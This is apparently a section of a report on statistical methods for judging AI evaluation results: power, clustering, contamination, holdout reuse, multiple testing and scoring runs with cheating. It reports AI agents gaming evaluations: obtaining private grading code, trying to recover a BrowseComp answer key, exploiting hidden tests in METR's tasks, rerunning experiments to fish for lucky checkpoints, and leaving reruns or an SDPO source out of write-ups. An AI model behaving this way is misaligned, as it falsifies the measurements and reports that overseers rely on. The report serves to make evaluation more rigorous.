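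| True gain | Tasks to show a gain above zero | Tasks to show a gain of at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,370 | 12,300 |
| 5 points | 490 | 1,360 |
| 7 points | 250 | 480 |
| 10 points | 120 | 180 |

The number of tasks needed depends on how far the true gain exceeds the margin, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. A system whose true gain is only slightly above the margin will almost never pass a test that is affordable to run. A developer who wants a reliable result from 400 tasks needs a true gain of about 7.5 points.

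The evaluator also has to guess σ beforehand, which mostly means guessing how often the two systems will differ. Two versions of one model may disagree on 10% of tasks and two unrelated models on 40%, and the second comparison would need about four times as many tasks to detect the same gain. The obvious basis for the guess is results from earlier versions. These calculations apply to a single comparison planned in advance, and testing many versions and reporting the best one produces far more false passes.

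### Tasks that share a source

The standard error above treats the 400 tasks as independent draws, but many tests contain groups of related tasks. A coding test may take dozens of tasks from one codebase, and a system that handles that codebase well will tend to do well on all of them. In a 2024 paper on error bars, Miller recommended standard errors that allow for such groups. Survey researchers had already been dealing with the same problem for decades.

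If the tasks come in groups of *m*, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. Grouping makes no difference when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1 every task in a group has the same result, so ten tasks from one codebase provide no more information than one.

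Suppose the 400 tasks come from 40 codebases, ten from each, and the correlation ρ within a codebase is only 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 400 tasks carry as much information as about 210 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.1 points and the p-value from 0.012 to 0.051, so the gain is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on real results and found very different values. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. For one small maths model, ρ between variants of a template was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. With 10 templates, the usual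 95% interval, which ignores the templates, was about as wide as with 100 and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, has much weaker grouping. Across 129 publicly submitted systems, the median ρ was about 0.03, though it ranged from under 0.01 to over 0.07. Much of the grouping came from some repositories having harder tasks than others. Even with grouping this weak, concentrating 40 tasks in two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

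These figures are for the scores of single systems. In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ measures how similar the *gains* are within a group. It can be much smaller, because the difficulty of a codebase that is hard for both systems cancels out, but it can also be substantial. For example, if the new system learned one programming framework especially well, its extra successes will cluster in the codebases that use it.

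Evaluators often correct for grouping by estimating ρ from the test itself or by resampling whole groups. Qiu found that these methods fail when the tasks come from only a few groups, which is when the correction matters most. With ten templates, intervals from resampling contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. With a single repository they never did, because differences between groups can't be estimated from one group. Taking ρ from earlier evaluations raised coverage to 93–98%. For SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as results from ten. The method did not work for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage on the most concentrated tests was still only 76–85%. This limits its use for many danger thresholds, which depend on repeated attempts.

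If ρ is high, the evaluator needs more sources. Going from five to ten variants of each template would have reduced Qiu's standard deviation by only about 2%.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Language models usually produce their answers partly at random, so a system may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Some of the 80 tasks on which the two systems differ may be ones that both solve about half the time. Running every task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise.

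Repeated runs of the same task also form a group. Suppose that half of the variance in the task-by-task scores comes from randomness between runs, and that the evaluator runs both systems five times on each of the 400 tasks. This gives 2,000 paired results, with *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, so the design effect is 3. The standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.7 points. If the observed gain stays at 5 points, the lower bound rises to about 2.2 and the system passes condition (a).

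An evaluator who forgot the grouping and treated all 2,000 results as independent would get a standard error of 1.0 and a lower bound of 3.4, which is far too optimistic. No number of repeats would bring the standard error below 1.6 points, because the measured gain would still depend on which 400 tasks are in the test. If new tasks are available, adding them is a better use of the money than running more repeats.

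Repeated runs help much more on some tests than on others. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates variation between runs from variation between questions in results from 22 language models. The models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one of word problems about small tables and one of questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied less between runs but more between questions. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for the logic questions, and extra questions are more useful for the table problems.

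NIST used a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. When its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals than simple averages do. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a Bayesian framework, HiBayES, for data with several levels, such as repeated runs within questions and questions within subject areas. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a statistical model of how success rates vary between tasks, and its estimates from five trials per task closely follow those from 80. These methods get more information from expensive runs, but readers have to trust more assumptions.

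### Variation that more tasks cannot remove

Condition (a) compares models from two training recipes, and training involves chance too. The random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its data, so two runs of the same recipe produce models with somewhat different scores. If the laboratory trains one model with each recipe, the new model may be better just because its seed was luckier.

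Suppose that models from the same recipe differ in true score with a standard deviation of τ, and that the laboratory trains *s* models with each recipe. Roughly, the variance of the gain is then

σ²/*n* + 2τ²/*s*.

With τ = 1.5 points and one model per recipe, the standard error in the example rises from 2.2 to 3.1 points. Adding tasks shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited tasks, the standard error would be 2.1 points and an observed gain of 5 points would have a lower bound of about 1.5, so the agent would still fail condition (a). Five training runs per recipe would reduce the seeds' contribution to the standard error from 2.1 to 0.95 points. They would also let the laboratory estimate τ, which it can't do from one run of each. An estimate from so few runs is itself uncertain, so the multiplier would need to be somewhat larger than 1.645.

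Whether a gain has to hold across training seeds depends on the claim. A company that says its new model is better than its last one is comparing two specific models that customers will use, so it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced. But a claim that an agent improves training is about a training recipe, or the agent's ability to find good recipes, so the gain has to hold for other seeds. Training large models repeatedly costs so much that laboratories may have to test the recipe on small models and then argue that the gain carries over to large ones.

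A claim about the agent itself needs a further test, because an agent that found a good recipe once may not find one again. Ning and colleagues started fresh runs of their research agents on two problems and counted how often they matched the level an earlier run had reached. With full feedback from their experiments, the new runs did so in 9 of 30 attempts on one problem and 16 of 30 on the other. The original results were real, but it would have been false to claim that the agents reliably produce them.

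Using a language model as the judge can add a similar problem. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 such judgements and found that judges differ in which systems they favour. This bias averages out only with more judges, however many questions are used. On four question sets scored from 0 to 5, the smallest difference that could be distinguished from noise ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28. The panel behind these limits included a deliberately weak judge, so a better panel could probably detect somewhat smaller differences. Asking judges which of two answers they prefer removed most of the disagreement between them. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so judges have to see each pair in both orders.

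Testing a judge's raw scores for significance can produce false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's (2026) simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, false positives on five-point ratings were most common when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect". A plausible explanation is that a precise judge's scores contain little noise, so even a small systematic preference can appear significant. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random subset, using their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the full results, a method known as prediction-powered inference.

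### When there are few tasks

The 1.645 in the lower bound comes from the bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies using this curve, because the average of many independent results approximately follows it. But good tasks for advanced systems are expensive, so some tests have only a few dozen.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop relying on the central limit theorem for small tests. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for systems whose true ability they knew, and checked how often the confidence intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single system contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. The problem is most obvious at extreme scores. If a system answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the standard error is zero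 and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the system's ability.

Comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that on 20 tasks the new system solves three that the old one missed, and the old one solves none that the new one missed. The formula gives a gain of 15 points, a standard error of 8 and a p-value of 0.03, which looks significant. But if the systems were equally good, the new one would still win all three of the tasks they differ on one time in eight. The normal approximation is reliable only when the systems differ on enough tasks. It worked well in the main example because they differed on 80, and a 400-task test where they differed on only three would have the same problem as the 20-task test.

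For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width at 0% or 100%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two systems' results. They deliberately don't give a sample size above which the central limit theorem is safe to use. They accept that it works for large tests, but say the alternatives do no worse there, so an evaluator has little reason to risk using it.

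Bowyer and colleagues make a convincing case against the standard interval, but their evidence for the Bayesian alternatives is weaker than it looks. Their main simulations drew the true abilities from the distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, and a Bayesian interval always has the right coverage on average under that condition. Their simulations with other distributions showed only that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

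Arawjo later compared many more methods on simulated and real evaluation data with 15 to 100 items. For paired pass/fail results, the Bonett-Price interval did better than the Bayesian method in the worst cases, gave fewer false positives and ran much faster. It adds one imaginary task that only the first system passes and one that only the second passes, then applies the ordinary formula. This moves the one-sided lower bound from about +2 points to −2 in the 20-task example, and changes it by less than a tenth of a point in the 400-task example. For the p-value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting, and none was reliable on paired pass/fail data even with 100 items.

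### Official guidance and common practice

Governments have begun to give advice on this, but it is less specific than the research. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, the draft calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

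The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent, running several trials per item and, where possible, choosing the number of items with a power analysis. It describes registering the research approach before collecting data as best practice. It does not name a paired test or a correction for grouped tasks, and it treats the interpretation of results as out of scope.

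An evaluator could therefore follow the network's advice and still reach the wrong verdict in the example. The old system's 95% interval runs from about 57% to 67%, and the new system's from about 62% to 72%. Because the intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the test showed no difference, although the paired test shows one. Guidance for comparisons should recommend an interval around the *gain*.

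Following the network's advice on splitting data also reduces the final test's statistical power. If an evaluator uses 70–80% of a 400-task benchmark for tuning, only 80 to 120 tasks remain for the final score. With 100 tasks, the new system would need an observed gain of about 7 points to be significantly better than the old one and about 9 to meet condition (a). However, the guide says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. For a pass rule, it makes sense to calculate first how many tasks the final test needs, then tune on the rest.

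Published research often lacks even the basic figures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that presented benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just 17.1% used any random sampling to choose tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on the data that was easiest to get. Choosing tasks without random sampling also makes the intervals less informative, because a standard error describes the uncertainty about a wider population only if the tasks are roughly a random sample of it. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so an interval computed from its questions won't show how well a model performs on harder numbers.

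Anand's audit of 628 papers found that between 46% and 67% reported uncertainty in some form. This doesn't necessarily mean that practice has improved, because the audit covered a different set of papers and counted any kind of uncertainty. Fewer than one in four papers stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

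## How held-out tests weaken through leaks, reuse and repeated tries

A p-value or confidence bound is valid only if the tasks are new to the system and the evaluator runs the test once, as planned. In practice, test questions end up in training data, developers check the same held-out score many times, and laboratories try many versions and report the best. The formulas don't account for these problems, so the real chance of a false pass can be far above the stated 5%.

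### Test tasks in the training data

Developers train language models on text and code from the internet, so a model's training data may include a public test later used to evaluate it. For example, each of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified requires fixing a real problem in a public project, and the project's own fix is public too.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to OpenAI's safety policy, in which completing software tasks autonomously was a key component of one risk level. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests reject correct solutions.

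To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the official fix and the hidden tests, and 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each model revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away in its own questions. OpenAI found that each model had been exposed to some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact code change when given only a task's ID number.

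A search like this can show that a model has seen a task but can't rule it out, because a model may use something it has learned without being able to recite it. The search also doesn't measure how many points a leak adds to the score. One indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's later history. On a 500-task test, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Leaks may not explain all 31 successes, but an effect of that size could account for the whole rise.

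The flawed tests, by contrast, lower scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require a function name that the task description doesn't give, and others check for features it doesn't specify. A model that had not seen the answers would score about 84% if it failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others. A pass rule that required 90% would therefore mostly select models that had seen the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

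Developers can keep copies of a public test out of their training data by filtering for a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the test's creators put in its files. The filter misses forum posts that discuss solutions, and would also miss the original repositories SWE-bench took its tasks from. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks, and says it will invest in privately written tests. In GDPval, one such test, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers.

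A private test set stops a model from learning the tasks from the web, but it also makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Anyone can check OpenAI's complaints about the SWE-bench tasks because those tasks are public. Keeping a test set private also depends on everyone who handles it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. The systems under test can also get hold of private material, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they obtained private grading code from the company's own computers.

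### When the answer becomes public

A test can also lose its value when someone publishes the answer. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers published too recently for the model to have seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong baseline to beat.

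Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline when both methods had about the same training time and only the part of the gain that falls within the task was counted. A more generous estimate is 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Even the 15% seems to come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Before Epoch had finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Astra's write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch had not changed the task, but it no longer measured whether these two models could invent a method. Owen and Bye attribute Astra's score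 mostly to memorisation, so a chart comparing it with Sol's would give a misleading impression of rapid progress in inventing methods.

However, knowing the method was not enough to pass. Neither of the newer models matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text. Part of the gap between Sol and SDPO may therefore come from trouble carrying out ideas rather than a lack of them. The study covers only one human method, and another might have been easier or harder to match. A pass rule based on this kind of test must state the latest training date for which it is valid, and the evaluator needs a steady supply of new papers.

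### Fitting to the held-out score

Held-out scores reveal information about the tasks even if nobody sees the tasks. If a developer repeatedly makes a change, checks the held-out score, and keeps the change when the score rises, then after a few hundred rounds many of the kept changes will be ones that happened to suit these particular tasks.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing held-out data can inflate a predictor's score even when there is nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label independent of those numbers, and split the examples into a training half and a held-out half. Any predictor of the label would be right 50% of the time on new examples. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training half, checked each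 correlation on the held-out half, and built a predictor from 500 numbers whose correlation appeared in both. The predictor seemed to be right more than 63% of the time on both halves.

Each of those checks revealed very little about the held-out labels. By chance, about one number in 20 has a correlation of at least one standard error in the same direction in both halves, which is how the analyst found 500. A single one of them predicts the held-out labels correctly about 50.6% of the time, but combining all 500 in a vote raises the accuracy to 63%. Agreement between the two halves is normally good evidence that a result is real, but here the analyst had used the held-out half to help choose the predictor.

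If the analyst had written down every predictor in advance, a correction for their number would have been enough. The correction is much harder when each choice depends on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which puts a program between the developer and the held-out tasks. The developer may do anything with a separate tuning set. For each new version, the program does the following:

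1. It computes the version's average score on the tuning set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus a small random amount.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the *tuning* score, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
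5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a version scores 70% on the tuning set and 68% on the held-out set, the program returns 70%. If the next version scores 78% and 69%, the program might return 69.6%, and the budget falls by one. Only versions that fit the tuning set too closely use up the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from fitting to the held-out half. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the 10,000 numbers informative, the analyst still found a good predictor.

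In theory, the number of versions a developer can test grows exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows more slowly than the square of the number of tasks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this quadratic limit as a weakness and offers an alternative for a wider class of hypotheses. For AI tests, the size of the held-out set is a more immediate problem. With the settings in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem, a developer would need about 5.5 million held-out tasks to keep every answer within 5 points of the truth for 100 versions, at 95% confidence and with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues note that those settings are not meant for direct use, and they used less demanding ones in their own experiment. On a test with 400 tasks, Thresholdout would probably still reduce overfitting, but the proof wouldn't apply.

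A simpler protection is to limit the number and length of the answers the developer receives. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible patterns, and each could lead the developer to a different next version. That version can therefore be up to about a million times as likely to pass the test falsely as one chosen without feedback. If the program gives at most two warnings in those 20 answers, only 211 patterns are possible, and the limit falls to 211 times. These limits are useful only when the test is large enough that a false pass on fresh tasks is extremely unlikely.

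Evaluators usually give feedback from one set of tasks and keep another for the final score. Bespoke Labs does this in a benchmark for AI agents that carry out research. An agent can submit as often as it likes within 24 hours and gets a validation score each time, but never sees its hidden test score. If the agent fits its work to the validation tasks, that should show in its hidden test score. The protection weakens if developers later see the hidden scores and use them to decide what to build next.

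Self-improving systems run their tests automatically, so reuse builds up quickly. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the AI evaluators that score the agents also evolve. A fixed held-out set of examples with known answers keeps the evaluators from drifting. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if its lower confidence bound on that set is higher, and only at checkpoints that get further apart each time. If the gaps double, a search of 1,000 steps has ten checkpoints. Iacob and colleagues chose this spacing to save computation, but it also limits how often the fixed set is used to choose an evaluator. The confidence bound gives less protection than it seems to, because the system picks the best of several challengers, while each challenger's bound is calculated as if it were the only one.

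### Trying many versions

Testing many versions and picking the best raises the chance of a false pass, even when every test uses fresh tasks. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 versions of an agent at the 5% level and none is better than the old one. Each version has a 95% chance of failing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false pass.

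The standard remedy is for the laboratory to limit the total chance of a false pass over the whole series. The Bonferroni method divides this limit equally among the tests. With a limit of 5% and 20 versions, each version is tested at a significance level of 0.25%. The chance of at least one false pass can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays within 5% even if the versions share the same tasks and their results are correlated.

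In the earlier example with 400 tasks, the new system's 5-point gain had a p-value of 0.012. That result passes if it came from a single planned test, but fails if the system was one of 20 candidate versions. With 20 versions, the laboratory needs about 1,050 tasks per version, instead of 490 for a single test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain. With 1,000 versions, it needs about 1,770. The number of tasks per version grows slowly, but the total cost of testing 1,000 versions is very high.

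Readers can correct for repeated tries only if they know how many there were. In Epoch's study, both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If runs of one recipe differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will on average beat the typical run by 2.3 points by chance, which is more than the hypothetical rule's smallest useful gain of 2 points.

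Dividing the work into two steps often takes fewer resources. The laboratory compares all 20 versions on tuning data, picks the best, and tests only that one on fresh held-out tasks. Only that version can then produce a false pass, so it can use the full 5% allowance for false passes. If it fails and the laboratory tests a second candidate on the held-out tasks, the number of chances for a false pass starts to rise again.

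### Checking the results as they arrive

Even with only one version, an evaluator can make many attempts by checking the results during the test and stopping when they look good, or by adding tasks after a disappointing result. Suppose the evaluator computes an ordinary two-sided p-value after each tenth of the tasks and declares a difference as soon as it falls below 0.05. If there is no true difference, this produces a false alarm about 19% of the time. With an unlimited supply of tasks and a check after each one, a false alarm is eventually certain.

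Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results after every task. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the new system is no better. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 for each task that only the new system solves and by 0.8 for each task that only the old one solves. Other tasks leave it unchanged. If the systems are equally good, the stake does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality implies that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore declare a pass as soon as the stake reaches 20 without raising the false-pass rate above that limit.

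This freedom costs some power. In the 400-task example, the new system alone solved 50 tasks and the old system alone solved 30. The stake would finish at

1.2<sup>50</sup> × 0.8<sup>30</sup> ≈ 11.3.

Even with the best multipliers chosen in hindsight, 1.25 and 0.75, the stake would reach only 12.5. Data that pass the ordinary test at the 5% level therefore fail this one, unless the stake had reached 20 earlier. But the evaluator can continue testing, and if the two systems keep winning tasks at the same rates, the stake reaches 20 after about 495 tasks.

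### A self-modifying system with an error budget

An AI system that keeps changing itself faces all of these problems at once. It produces many candidates, each one depends on earlier results, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites part of itself only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. Such a proof is almost impossible to obtain for a neural network whose performance can only be measured with noise. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and has since been rewritten with new experiments.

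The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data. It then picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the test. Before seeing any new evidence, it assigns the attempt a number and a share of the error budget. Both versions then attempt the same freshly drawn tasks. If the candidate passes the test at the assigned level, it becomes the current version. Otherwise, nothing changes. The system records the share as spent either way, even if the attempt was interrupted, and bases its next proposal on the current version.

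Equal shares don't work when the number of attempts is unknown, so the shares have to shrink. One schedule gives attempt *k* the level

*α*<sub>*k*</sub> = *δ* / [*k*(*k* + 1)],

where *δ* is the total budget. With *δ* = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however long the series runs. As long as each test is valid given everything that came before it, the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%. The reasoning is the same as for Bonferroni, and it holds even though the system uses past results to choose its next candidate.

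Wu and colleagues first tried this on a small numerical problem with 36 tasks, where they could compute the true effect of every change. They simulated 2,000 histories of 40 rounds under each policy.

| Policy | Histories with at least one useless or harmful change | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever passes an eight-task screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
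| Confirm each candidate at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm each candidate within the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirming results on new draws clearly helped, though it took nearly nine times the resources. Adding the error budget brought no further improvement. With a stricter standard for solving a task, even the quick screen made no mistakes and ended with the same success rate.

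In a second set of simulations, with artificial gains and losses, the budget cut the share of histories with at least one useless or harmful change from between 3.4% and 4.0% under separate 5% tests to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, because separate tests let a harmful change through in at most one history out of 2,000. The budget also blocked real improvements. When even the larger available gains were small, the system adopted an average of 0.32 improvements per history with the budget, compared with 1.30 under separate tests. If a bad change is easy to undo, giving up three quarters of the improvements to avoid a few useless changes is a poor trade. The budget makes more sense when each pass leads to a public claim, or when the series runs for thousands of attempts and separate 5% tests would let many useless changes through.

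Much of the loss comes from the shrinking shares. For one small gain, the chance of passing was 29% at a fixed 5% level but only 4.6% at the tenth attempt's level. Wu and colleagues calculated that no test limited to the same 512 observations could raise that second chance above 14.6%.

The paper's one experiment with a real learning system trained an image classifier and allowed two attempts to improve it. The first candidate used a lower learning rate and beat the current model by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 random draws from a pool of confirmation images, so the system adopted it. The second candidate was trained from the adopted model and had scored 0.43 points higher on development data. On the confirmation draws, it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. In a final check on 12,804 separate images, the original model scored 65.4%, the adopted one 77.35% and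 the rejected one 77.39%. The two attempts used two thirds of the error budget. The experiment shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to show whether the error rate is below 5%.

The rewritten paper also no longer counts the successes reported in 2025 on CIFAR-10 (another image test) and LunarLander (a simulated landing game) as certified improvements, because their lower bounds were below zero. On CIFAR-100, a larger image test, matched pairs of runs show a gain of 1.5 points. The earlier figure of 5.5 used a different baseline.

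The guarantee covers only the quantity that the test measures. In the image experiment, that was accuracy on one fixed pool of 49,968 images. Fresh random draws from the pool keep the test valid for the pool, but over many rounds a system could fit those images without getting better at others. An error budget also can't correct for a badly chosen objective or for confirmation data that leaked into training. The system must not be able to alter the evaluator, the data or the record of the budget. If the kind of task changes over time, someone has to justify the test again. Any gain above zero is enough for a change to be adopted, so a long series of certified changes could still add up to less than the smallest useful gain.

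The guarantee also doesn't ensure that improvement will continue. Wu and colleagues prove that if the shares add up to a finite budget and the evidence from any one attempt can favour a change only up to a fixed strength, the system will adopt only finitely many changes, even if it keeps proposing good ones forever. Collecting more evidence for later attempts can avoid this. Starting again with a new budget would also let the system continue, but the original 5% limit would no longer cover its whole history.

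## Limits on cheating and unsafe behaviour

Condition (b) of the hypothetical rule requires evidence that the agent's cheating rate is below 1%. Condition (a) doesn't fully cover this, because an evaluator calculating the gain can refuse credit only for cheating that someone has noticed. Cheating would also matter even if every test score were correct, because a system that games its tests may also game the work its users give it. A separate cap prevents a large gain from making up for cheating, as it could in a single overall score, so an agent that gains 10 points but cheats in 3% of its runs fails.

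### What counts as cheating

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the task stated a rule against it or the model should have known better. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a narrower definition for programming tasks, counting an agent as cheating only if it broke the stated rules, for example by tailoring its code to particular test inputs. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest.

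If an agent looks up answers during a test whose instructions don't mention the internet, NIST's definition of cheating covers this, but a definition based on stated rules does not. Such lookups can have a large effect on scores. NIST cites a Scale AI evaluation in which blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

NIST's definition is the right one for deciding whether a score measures an ability, because a copied answer inflates the score regardless of what the model understood. The instructions matter more for predicting how an agent will behave at work, because an agent that breaks an explicit rule is more worrying than one that uses a loophole nobody mentioned. An evaluator can record both kinds of behaviour, but has to state in the pass criterion which kind the cap limits.

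A limit on cheating also has to state whether failed attempts count. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes an Anthropic analysis that found 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key to a test called BrowseComp. Only the two successful attempts could have inflated the score, but all 18 belong in a count of how often the model tries to cheat.

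### How to score a run with cheating

In the earlier comparison on 400 held-out tasks, the new system solved 268 and the old one 248. Suppose reviewers find that the new system cheated on 20 of the 268 tasks it solved, and that the old system failed 12 of those 20 and solved the other 8.

If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as successes, the gain is still 5 points. If the evaluator removes the 20 tasks, the new system solved 248 of the remaining 380 and the old one solved 240, a gain of 2.1 points. If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, both systems solved 248 of 400 and the gain is zero.

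Nobody knows how many of the 20 tasks the new system could have solved honestly. If reviewers caught every cheat, the honest gain is between zero points, which counts all 20 tasks as failures, and 5 points, which counts them all as successes. Removing the tasks gives a figure in between, but this assumes that they resemble the rest, and a system may cheat mostly on the tasks that are hardest to solve honestly.

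The claim determines which of these to use. For an achievement claim, cheating runs should count as failures, so that a pass can't depend on them. For a rule-out claim, it is safer to count them as successes. If the score is below the danger threshold even then, the cheating can't have hidden a dangerous ability. When the two treatments lead to different verdicts, the best solution is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. (In a hacking test, a system that breaks into the grading software may have shown exactly the skill the evaluator was looking for.)

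### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that used METR's software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The treatment of cheating affected the estimate more than anything else did. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR adds that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

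| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Remove | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. One proposal described earlier would halt development at a horizon of two months, or about 330 working hours. Sol would be far below that limit by METR's usual method, but might be close to or past it if the cheating runs counted as successes.

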